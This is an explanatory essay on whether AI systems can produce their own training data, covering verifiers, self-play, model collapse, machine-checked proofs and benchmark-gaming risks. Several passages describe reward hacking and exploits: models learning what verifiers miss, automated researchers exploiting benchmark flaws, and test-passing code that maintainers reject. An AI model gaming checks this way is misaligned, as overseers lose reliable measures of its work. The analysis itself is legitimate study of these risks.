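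### Data that companies won't share

Outside AI research, much of the useful data belongs to other firms. Davidson explains that these firms refuse to share it because their private data may be their main advantage, and an AI trained on it could end up working for competitors. He observes that AI companies' most successful pitch to business customers is a promise never to train on the customers' data.

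Laboratories get around some of this by hiring people who know the work, which is part of what they use Mercor for. Project Mercury's former bankers are another example. Former employees can show how they would build a financial model, but they can't bring the firm's files or the results of its past deals.

Davidson suggests two kinds of contract that might persuade the firms themselves. In the first, the AI company buys the data for more than the firm expects to earn from it, perhaps paying in its own shares. It could afford this because an AI trained on many firms' data would create more value than any one firm could. Some small companies may already be open to such offers. Huxiu describes the founder of a profitable AI app who asked a friend at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek for technical advice. The friend told him to give up the product and sell data instead, and he felt tempted when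 he saw the prices. Davidson concedes that other managers may want to keep running their business, or may hold out for more money.

He finds the second kind more convincing. The AI company trains a model on one firm's data under an exclusive agreement, and the model works only for that firm. The firm keeps its advantage, but the AI learns more slowly because firms don't pool their data. A firm with 50 people in a given job would need almost seven years to record the 333 years of experience that 1,000 people could supply in four months.

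Exclusive agreements also depend on trust. According to 茄子, Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a cyberattack on the company in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July. Huxiu reports a four-terabyte leak and a class action against Mercor. Employees may resist recording work that an AI would then take over. Davidson nevertheless expects holdouts in competitive industries to give way once one firm has adopted AI, and guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in those industries within a year of the explosion.

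Reed thinks data owners have more bargaining power than they realise, and cites Ukraine as a country that already uses it. He suggests that AI companies might respond by entering industries and running businesses themselves, which would give them the data without a contract. But building a competitor to an established firm would probably take years, so this would not help during an intelligence explosion.

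### Months and years

| Kind of human data | Within a few months | Over several years |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Fixed | Grows as people write |
| Tasks and judgements from large professions | Grows with spending; Mercor's revenue doubled in four months | Grows until experts can no longer write tasks that are hard enough |
| Tasks from the few leading specialists in a field | Nearly fixed | Grows as more people train |
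| Recordings of a laboratory's own researchers | Available at once, except for long projects | Includes long projects, while people still do the research |
| Recordings of common jobs elsewhere | Hundreds of years of experience per job if firms agree, and little if they refuse | Grows with contracts and repeated rounds |
| Long projects and one-person roles | Fixed | Grows only as the work happens |

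Even the kinds of human data that can be expanded within months would grow much more slowly than software efficiency. At Davidson and Houlden's rate of one doubling of software efficiency every three months, an explosion that fits three years of progress into one contains twelve doublings. If laboratories quadrupled the amount of human data in the same year, which is two doublings, each unit of data would have to support about a thousand times as much effective compute as when the explosion began.

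## Can automated researchers make their own training data?

If laboratories quadruple their human data while software efficiency doubles twelve times, AI systems will have to make most of the missing training data themselves. They can already do so in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. A model attempts a problem many times, a verifier discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest. People still supply the model's initial training text, many of the questions, and the definition of a correct answer, but these inputs need not grow as fast as the data made from them. It is much less clear how much of the rest of AI research this method can cover.

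### Why checking can be easier than solving

A person could find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn, and would reach the answer, 83 × 97, on the 23rd try. Setting the problem and checking the answer each take one multiplication. A system can therefore set and mark problems that it cannot yet solve. Forethought relies on this difference in effort when it argues that the quality of training data will not stop improving when it reaches human level.

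Programs are also fairly easy to check. A test for a sorting program only has to check that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Mathematical proofs used to be harder, because checking one took an expert. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in June 2025 of training models on long proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* still described research-level proofs as hard to confirm without expert review.

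Proof checkers remove most of that work. Lean, the most widely used, is a programming language for mathematics. Its kernel, a small piece of code, tests each step against basic axioms and rejects any that does not follow. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

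A person still has to read the theorem's statement in the file to check that it is the one mathematicians meant to prove, because the kernel can't check this. Reading the statement takes far less time than reading the proof.

### One round of the cycle

OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes an early version of the generate, check and train cycle. A prover for Lean trained on each new proof it found and then tried harder problems. It eventually solved two problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

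Suppose a model solves a type of problem 5% of the time, and the laboratory has it attempt each problem 100 times. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.4%. On average, 5 attempts are right and 95 are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, the laboratory keeps 5 correct answers and 0.95 wrong ones, so 84% of what it keeps is correct, without anyone having had to demonstrate a solution.

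If p is the success rate and f the false-accept rate, the share of correct answers among those kept is:

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

Training on the kept answers might raise the success rate to 20%, and then 96% of the answers kept from the next batch would be correct. But the model learns little from problems it can already solve, so the laboratory moves on to harder ones and the success rate drops again.

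| Success rate | Attempts per correct answer | Share correct, 1% false accepts | Share correct, 0.01% false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 20 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 91% |

A verifier that works well on moderately hard problems can fail on very hard ones, because keeping the data equally clean requires the rate at which it accepts wrong solutions to fall about as fast as the rate at which the model finds correct ones. Proof checkers almost never accept a wrong proof, while a typical software test suite misses some bugs.

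The verifier's mistakes also follow patterns, so a model trained on wrong answers that passed the check learns what the verifier overlooks. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns the score without doing the task. If 10% of wrong answers passed instead of 1%, only 34% of the kept answers in the example would be correct.

The cycle uses compute in place of people's time. If the success rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, the number of attempts per correct answer rises from 20 to 1,000. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run that many attempts only if its model keeps improving or each attempt takes less compute.

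### When models train on their own output

Even correct answers can make poor training data if they are too alike. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version only on text from the version before. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

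Sampling explains much of this. If a fact appears on average once in every 10,000 sentences, a sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample cannot pass the fact on, so rare material disappears over the generations and the output becomes less varied.

Laboratories have a simple remedy. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, and the models did not collapse in experiments with text, images and molecules. In the simplest case they analysed, linear regression, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. When the data accumulates, the error after n generations is at most:

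starting error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total.

In these experiments, nobody checked the generated data. A verifier would remove wrong answers, but it would not restore lost variety, since five correct proofs of a theorem may all use the same trick. Forethought reports that with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that keeps some human data. A laboratory can reuse the same human data in every round, so it does not need more for this purpose, at least until AI research moves beyond what the old text describes.

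### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The cycle above stores correct answers as examples. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards skips this step and adjusts the model directly from the verifier's score. A typical method samples, say, 16 answers to a problem and gives each a score of 1 or 0. If four are right, the average is 0.25, so training makes the four correct answers more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. This happens for 44% of problems if each answer has a 5% chance of being right, and for 98% if the chance is 0.1%.

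*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, to reason without demonstrations. The laboratory started with a model that had only been pretrained and used reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. During this training, the model's score on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to over 70%. People had still written the pretraining text and supplied the questions with their answers.

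The number of questions is easier to expand. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind built its AlphaProof system around Lean from the outset. AlphaProof translated about a million problems written by people into about 80 million Lean statements, then tried to prove or disprove each one. A mistranslated problem was still a useful exercise, because Lean can check a proof of any precise statement, even one nobody intended.

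Critics doubt that reinforcement learning teaches a model anything it could not already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) counted how many problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. With one attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. In the worked example, a model with a 5% success rate already solves almost every problem within 100 attempts, so raising the rate to 60% would make it far more reliable but add few newly solvable problems.

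In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can do more than bring out what a model learned in pretraining, so human text need not set the limit. They trained a small model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed even with the largest number of attempts they tried.

The difference between improving old skills and learning new ones also matters less over long tasks. If a proof has 1,000 steps and the model gets each right 99% of the time, it gets the whole proof right about once in 23,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99.9% a step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now produce proofs that were practically out of reach. This helps explain how models with largely human knowledge could solve problems that no person had solved, though greater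 reliability doesn't help when a problem needs an idea that the model never produces.

### Models that set their own problems

In most of these experiments, people chose the problems. In games, self-play removes the need for this, because the learner's opponent is always about as good as the learner and so provides challenges of the right difficulty. AlphaZero began with only the rules of chess and played 44 million games against itself. It searched ahead before each move and trained its network to predict both the move that the search ranked highest and the winner of the game.

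Mathematics and programming have no opponent to play against, so researchers train a model to set problems for itself. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had one model both set and solve short programming puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system checked every answer by running code. For setting a puzzle, the model earned a reward equal to 1 minus the share of its attempts that succeeded, or nothing if none did. A puzzle it solved once in eight attempts therefore earned 0.875, and one it solved every time earned nothing.

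The experiment began with a single trivial program and used no human-written puzzles. The model trained only on code, but its average score on mathematics tests rose by 15.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.65 points for comparable models trained on programming problems chosen by experts. The remaining human inputs were the pretraining data and the programming language, whose rules determine what counts as correct.

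R-Zero also removes the outside check. Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model to set mathematics problems and another to solve them, and treated the solver's most common answer as correct. The problem-setter's reward was highest when about half of the solver's answers agreed. Over three rounds, the average mathematics score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 49% to about 55%. But as the problems became harder, the share of majority answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%, because a majority vote is a poor check when most attempts share the same mistake.

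The gains in both experiments may partly reflect skills the models already had. Both experiments used models from Alibaba's Qwen family. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards often failed to improve models from other families. Small gains from self-play on Qwen models are therefore weak evidence that a model can teach itself something new.

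Self-play between copies of one model is also limited because the problem-setter knows nothing the solver doesn't. In *SPICE*, Bo Liu and colleagues (2025) let the problem-setter read documents that they hid from the solver. This improved results in mathematics and general reasoning, but it again relied on human text as a source of questions. People don't have to write such text any faster, because one document can support many questions, though a model will learn less from each reuse.

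### Environments built by AI

In programming, AI can build RL environments by breaking working software. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, gave an agent real software projects and trained it to insert bugs and fix them, using tests to check each fix. The agent improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and did better than an agent trained on bugs that people had described.

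The agent needed no human descriptions of faults, but people had written the projects and many of the tests. One project can supply many different bugs, so the same human work supports much more training than it would if engineers built each environment by hand. The supply of bugs still depends on the software, and an agent that breaks and repairs a simple program thousands of times learns little about designing a complicated one.

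Laboratories also have AI create tasks that involve tools such as databases and web services. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it had used this approach to produce more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 complex instructions for its V3.2 model.

This method should suit AI research better than most other work. Forethought points out that an AI company can watch its own systems fail at research tasks and then have AI write tests, scoring rubrics and environments aimed at those failures. Human experts can help until AI surpasses them, which Forethought expects to happen fairly deep into the explosion. Sceptics told Transformer that in other industries, a model would need real-world data before it could simulate a workplace well.

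When the same model writes an environment's task, test and answer, one misunderstanding can affect all three. Human-built environments share this risk to a lesser degree. In the worked example, such misunderstandings raise the false-accept rate for the mistakes the model is most likely to make. The problem affects rubrics that a language model writes and applies, but not checks that run code or verify a proof.

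### Learning from longer thinking

A model can also teach itself by thinking for longer than usual. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed this idea, which researchers call iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means spending more compute on a question, for example by running many copies of the model or giving one copy more time. Distillation then trains the model to give the better answer directly. The next round amplifies the improved model, so it starts from a higher level. AlphaZero learned in the same way, by training its network to predict the moves that its search had found.

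Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to small language models in *rStar-Math*. Their model built each solution step by step, ran code to test the steps and searched through alternatives, while a second model learned to score the steps. They trained both models on the best solutions and repeated the process four times, using 747,000 problems with known answers. One small language model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 58.8% to 90.0%. The model searched through alternatives during the final test, so the 90.0% overstates what it had learned to do unaided.

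The method works only if extra thinking finds answers that quick thinking misses and something confirms they are right. If ten times as much thinking raises accuracy from 5% to 6%, there is little to distil. Without a way to check answers, training can also make the model more confident in its mistakes, as R-Zero's majority vote shows.

Long thinking can be cheap. In August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open mathematical problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per problem, less than Mercor pays its experts on average for two hours of work. The estimate probably leaves out failed attempts at other problems, and people helped turn the solutions into manuscripts. Other results cost far more.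 The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, involved a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in compute.

A long solution may also need shortening before it is worth learning from. The first machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had 17.4 million lines of code. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, working with the company's model Claude, cut it to 76,000 lines in five days, and the short version passed independent checks. They also produced a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. A laboratory could train on the short proof with a small fraction of the compute the original would need, and the checker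 would guarantee that the proof was still complete.

### What models have proved

Results in mathematics are the strongest evidence that models can produce correct work beyond what people have managed. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI turned to open problems after its model had saturated its mathematics benchmarks. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and on 6 October 2026 published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The average result took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt.

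If each family solved one problem, the success rate would be about 9%, not far from the 5% in the worked example. The verifier is therefore essential, but at first it covered only part of the release. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. It acknowledged that results without a Lean proof might contain mistakes.

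Independent mathematicians have since checked some of the release. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists several Lean proofs by outsiders, including one on infinity-harmonic functions and two that extend OpenAI's bound on how fast computers can multiply matrices. Others formalised weaker or refined versions of its result on the Riemann zeta function. These proofs confirm only some of the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the advisory group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

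A stronger case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day after four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

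The proof can serve as checked training data before anyone fully understands it. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cited the Fields medallist James Maynard as saying that no human fully understood the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz's six-page account of the central argument, published on 2 December.

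Other results had problems in areas that Lean doesn't cover. In September, OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A laboratory that trained a model on the pair as if one were a translation of the other would teach it a false match between words and code. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released another Navier–Stokes proof in November, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported at the time that nobody outside their team had checked it.

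OpenAI brought in five outside physicists to assess its claim that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. On 10 November they confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right question, but they do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remains unpublished. The result covers only the first half of the official prize problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

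These proofs also depended on human ideas. The Yang–Mills proof built on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He thinks the second half of the problem is much further off because it has no comparable starting point. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's August release used recent human ideas without properly citing them.

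Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude towards a simpler version that he understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude then "far outpaced me". *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a computer science paper, reports a similar division of labour, in which the author chose the questions and AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code.

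People contributed a small share of the hours, but their work may have been very important. A model that can solve only problems for which people have laid the groundwork would run out of them during an intelligence explosion, though that might take a long time. OpenAI's October results weaken this objection because most needed only a single prompt, but people had posed the problems and often worked on them for decades.

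The new proofs provide plenty of training material. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that Alpöge's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code that people had written. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that Claude also completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 14 million lines long, in eleven days. But Sernau's 99.6% cut suggests that line counts greatly overstate how much there is to learn. None of these results measures how much a successor model would gain from training on the proofs.

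### Do the gains carry over to other work?

A laboratory can make almost unlimited training data for mathematics and code, so the value of this data depends on how well the gains transfer to other fields. Forethought distinguishes the transfer of a trained network from the transfer of a learning algorithm. A network trained on one task usually does poorly on a different one, but a learning algorithm that works in one field often works in others. For example, AlphaZero's chess network cannot play Go, but the same algorithm trained networks that mastered both games.

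The evidence on the first kind is mixed. *Absolute Zero* found that practice on code improved a model's mathematics, but the two subjects are closely related and the model had already learned both in pretraining. Forethought itself thinks that skills learned through reinforcement learning still generalise fairly weakly. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

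The second kind has better support. OpenAI said that its model that reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had no special training for the contest. The Decoder reports that, according to an OpenAI researcher, the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. This suggests that the training method transfers, but each use may still need its own tasks and scores.

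A software intelligence explosion would mainly require AI to transfer these skills to AI research. A laboratory can check much of that work by testing whether code runs and whether a new training method reaches a given score with less compute. But the second test takes a lot of time and compute because it requires training a model. If 5% of proposed changes work, finding one that works takes an average of 20 training runs, all on a fixed stock of chips.

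Automated researchers could test ideas with small training runs instead of large ones, but small runs are less reliable tests. Researchers who relied on them would reject algorithms that work only at large scale and could approve changes that help only small models. Such mistaken approvals do more damage as good ideas get rarer. Automated researchers could generate millions of proposals and still have few reliable examples of successful AI research to learn from.

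## What happens where answers cannot be checked inside the laboratory?

Software can check a proof or a program in seconds, but it can't check most other work, and sometimes nobody knows whether a decision was right until months later. Tom Reed's essay *The Goodhart Singularity* makes the fullest case that this limits what an intelligence explosion could produce.

Reed assumes that AI succeeds in automating AI research, but argues that AI systems confined to a data centre still would not learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. His argument is therefore mainly about how far the results of the feedback loop would reach. It would also apply to the loop itself if parts of AI research are as hard to check as those tasks.

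### Reed's argument

Reed first argues that AI systems seem to become good at whatever they have had the chance to practise, instead of improving evenly as they become more intelligent. He points out that an AI can outscore Stanford Law graduates on the bar exam, yet be far from able to practise law and still lose at noughts and crosses. He sees no reason why this unevenness should end once AI takes over AI research.

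Practice requires either a record of the work or a chance to try it, and Reed thinks most fields have no such record. He is fairly confident, for example, that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort.

Optimists reply that future AI will learn from much less data. Reed answers that greater efficiency doesn't help if there is no data at all. A learner a thousand times more efficient can get as much from ten examples as today's systems get from ten thousand, but it still needs some examples.

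A laboratory might try to simulate the missing practice, but Reed doubts this would work. One difficulty is judging success. Suppose Claude 8 designs an algorithm meant to make Claude 9 better at winning the American presidency. A simulated campaign could give Claude 9 a score, but only a real election would show whether the score reflected an ability to win.

The other difficulty is that a simulator lacks information about what people want. Reed borrows this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets bring together knowledge that no single person has. Customers reveal their preferences by what they buy, so there is no data on how they would respond to a new product until somebody offers it to them. Reed calls this part of his argument speculative. He compares the problem to playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks planning for it, but his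 plans fail within minutes of meeting the other players.

Few kinds of work have no useful data, so the arithmetic about zero data is correct but rarely applies. An apprentice electrician who has read the manual makes fewer mistakes on the first day, so written advice helps even without a record of the work. If AI starts with that advice and can collect a few real examples, learning efficiently from them matters a great deal. Reed needs to show that the first real examples take a long time to get.

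His point about preferences is strongest for new products and for situations where people react to what the AI does. It is weaker for routine work, where firms already have records of what customers accepted, though they may be reluctant to share them.

### Goodhart's law

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which Reed states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A test score usually rises with the ability it is meant to measure, but once people or AI systems try to raise the score directly, they also find ways to do so without improving the ability. In a "Goodhart singularity", AI systems would improve themselves against benchmarks and appear to approach superintelligence, but the gains would not carry over to work outside the laboratory.

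A large automated workforce could make this worse. Suppose researchers propose many changes to a model, and the laboratory adopts the one that scores highest on a benchmark. Each score is the change's real value plus a random error, and the values and errors follow bell curves of the same width. The exception is one proposal in a thousand, which exploits a flaw in the benchmark and gets a perfect score with no real value.

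| Proposals tested | Best score without exploits | Real value of that proposal | Chance that at least one proposal is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | almost 100% |

The scores and values are averages, in standard deviations of real value. Without exploits, half of the winning score is luck, but testing more proposals still finds better ones. With exploits, a laboratory will probably choose a good proposal if it tests ten, but will almost certainly choose a worthless one if it tests 10,000. The laboratory's researchers could repair the benchmark each time they noticed an exploit, but the outcome would then depend on whether they found flaws as quickly as the automated researchers generated proposals that exploited them.

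A benchmark can also leave out something important without anyone exploiting it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives an example in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). An AI agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task. Both would get the same benchmark score, but a company could automate the tasks the first agent handles and could not rely on the second for anything. Narayanan's team measured models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

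### Code that passed the tests

Reed's main evidence comes from programming, the field outside mathematics where automatic checking works best. Reed notes that project maintainers, who decide which changes enter a piece of software, would reject almost half of the AI-written bug fixes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified.

The figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these fixes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted about 68% of them.

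METR counted that 68% as a perfect score, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The models' pass rates on the automatic tests were still about 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to solve the original problem or broke other parts of the software.

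The tests rarely rejected valid fixes. Maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a valid fix for only one bug. The tests therefore mainly err by accepting bad fixes. If a laboratory used them to select training data, about half of the examples it kept would fall below the maintainers' standard.

METR's results are weaker than Reed suggests, though. He writes that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without raising acceptance rates, but METR found that acceptance rates rose too, by about 10 percentage points a year less than test scores. METR considers this difference weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, it shrinks to about 4 points, well within the margin of error. For one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

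The tests therefore exaggerated how good the models were but mostly ranked them correctly. This makes the tests more useful for training than the 24-point gap suggests, because a model can learn from inflated scores as long as better work still scores higher. METR also says the study doesn't show a fundamental limit on ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems.

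The maintainers' decisions were inconsistent too, since they rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had already accepted. Real-world feedback can be noisy, so a laboratory that trained on it would need many decisions to average out differences between reviewers.

### Can a laboratory check AI research?

Some AI research is easy to check because a laboratory can measure a model's speed or test score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents have already outperformed human experts on several such tasks, including improving models of about GPT-2's ability.

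Other improvements are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work such as making models cheaper to run more than it speeds up the design of new model architectures. The faster progress would then be temporary unless AI also improved the architectures. Suppose each kind of work accounts for half of the compute used. A tenfold efficiency gain in the easier half makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient, a hundredfold gain makes it 1.98 times as efficient, and no gain in that half alone can double overall efficiency.

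Research judgement, such as choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it and knowing when to give up on an idea, is harder still to check. To test it, Kirgis and colleagues developed what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The questions were how to control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data.

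For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then graded its two papers as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents handled the engineering on their own, running hundreds of experiments and fixing broken machines. Nine of the eleven researchers who answered a survey question about this in advance had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents' research decisions were much worse. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly based on small experiments, and with about 110 hours left wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been asked for could not exist.

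Each agent could ask AI reviewers for feedback, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a laboratory with a reliable AI judge of research could use it to train better researchers. The laboratory could then check research judgement internally.

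But the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers were reliable. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked as accurate as a good one. The agents' own reviewers usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Testing the reviewers properly would require a mixture of good and bad papers that people had already judged.

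Human judgements of research are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI trained on such decisions would learn some of the committees' arbitrary choices along with their good judgement.

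A study of two papers can't settle the question. The original authors also knew that an AI had written the papers they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. They repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model. They don't know how much progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research of this kind.

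However, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. If the comparison is sound, a laboratory can already measure at least some research judgement.

A laboratory can also study its own research directly, as Forethought notes, so it doesn't need to simulate a customer. Reed accepts this for coding, where he says Anthropic benefits from using its own product. His argument about unknown preferences is therefore a weak objection to the feedback loop itself. Delay is still a problem, because a laboratory may not learn for months whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

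### A loop that speeds up only some abilities

If AI research is easier to check than most other work, the loop could accelerate without making AI much better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing AI capabilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which help produce economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so the loop needs only those to sustain its acceleration.

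Broad capabilities accelerate only if they meet a stricter condition:

total strength of the narrow loop + change in the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities > 1

The first term includes the feedback of algorithmic efficiency on itself. The second is the percentage change in efficiency's effect on broad capabilities when efficiency rises by 1%. It is negative if better algorithms help less and less with practical work, for example because the data needed to learn that work is missing.

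As an invented example, let the first term be 1.3 and the second −0.4. Algorithmic efficiency accelerates because 1.3 is above 1, while broad capabilities slow down because the sum is only 0.9. If a 1% gain in efficiency initially raises broad capabilities by 0.5%, the two develop as follows:

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency (start = 1) | Growth rate of broad capabilities (start = 1) | Level of broad capabilities (start = 1) |
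|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 100-fold | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 7.9 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

In this example, broad capabilities never exceed about 3.5 times their starting level, however efficient the algorithms become. In Reed's extreme case, where there is no relevant data, better algorithms would have no effect on broad capabilities from the start.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to be strongest in work that is easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. AI might solve old mathematical problems and find new materials through computational chemistry while making slow progress in messier fields.

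From inside a laboratory, this could look like a general intelligence explosion, because training costs would fall and benchmark scores would rise faster each month. To tell the difference, the laboratory would need measures that its automated researchers had not optimised, such as how often outside maintainers accept their code or whether business customers renew their contracts.

Even an announcement that AI had built its own successor would be ambiguous. *AI as Normal Technology* points out that it could mean a language model proposed many small changes and kept the ones that worked, which Narayanan calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (an automated search for the best training settings). It could also mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world.

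### Feedback that comes only from use

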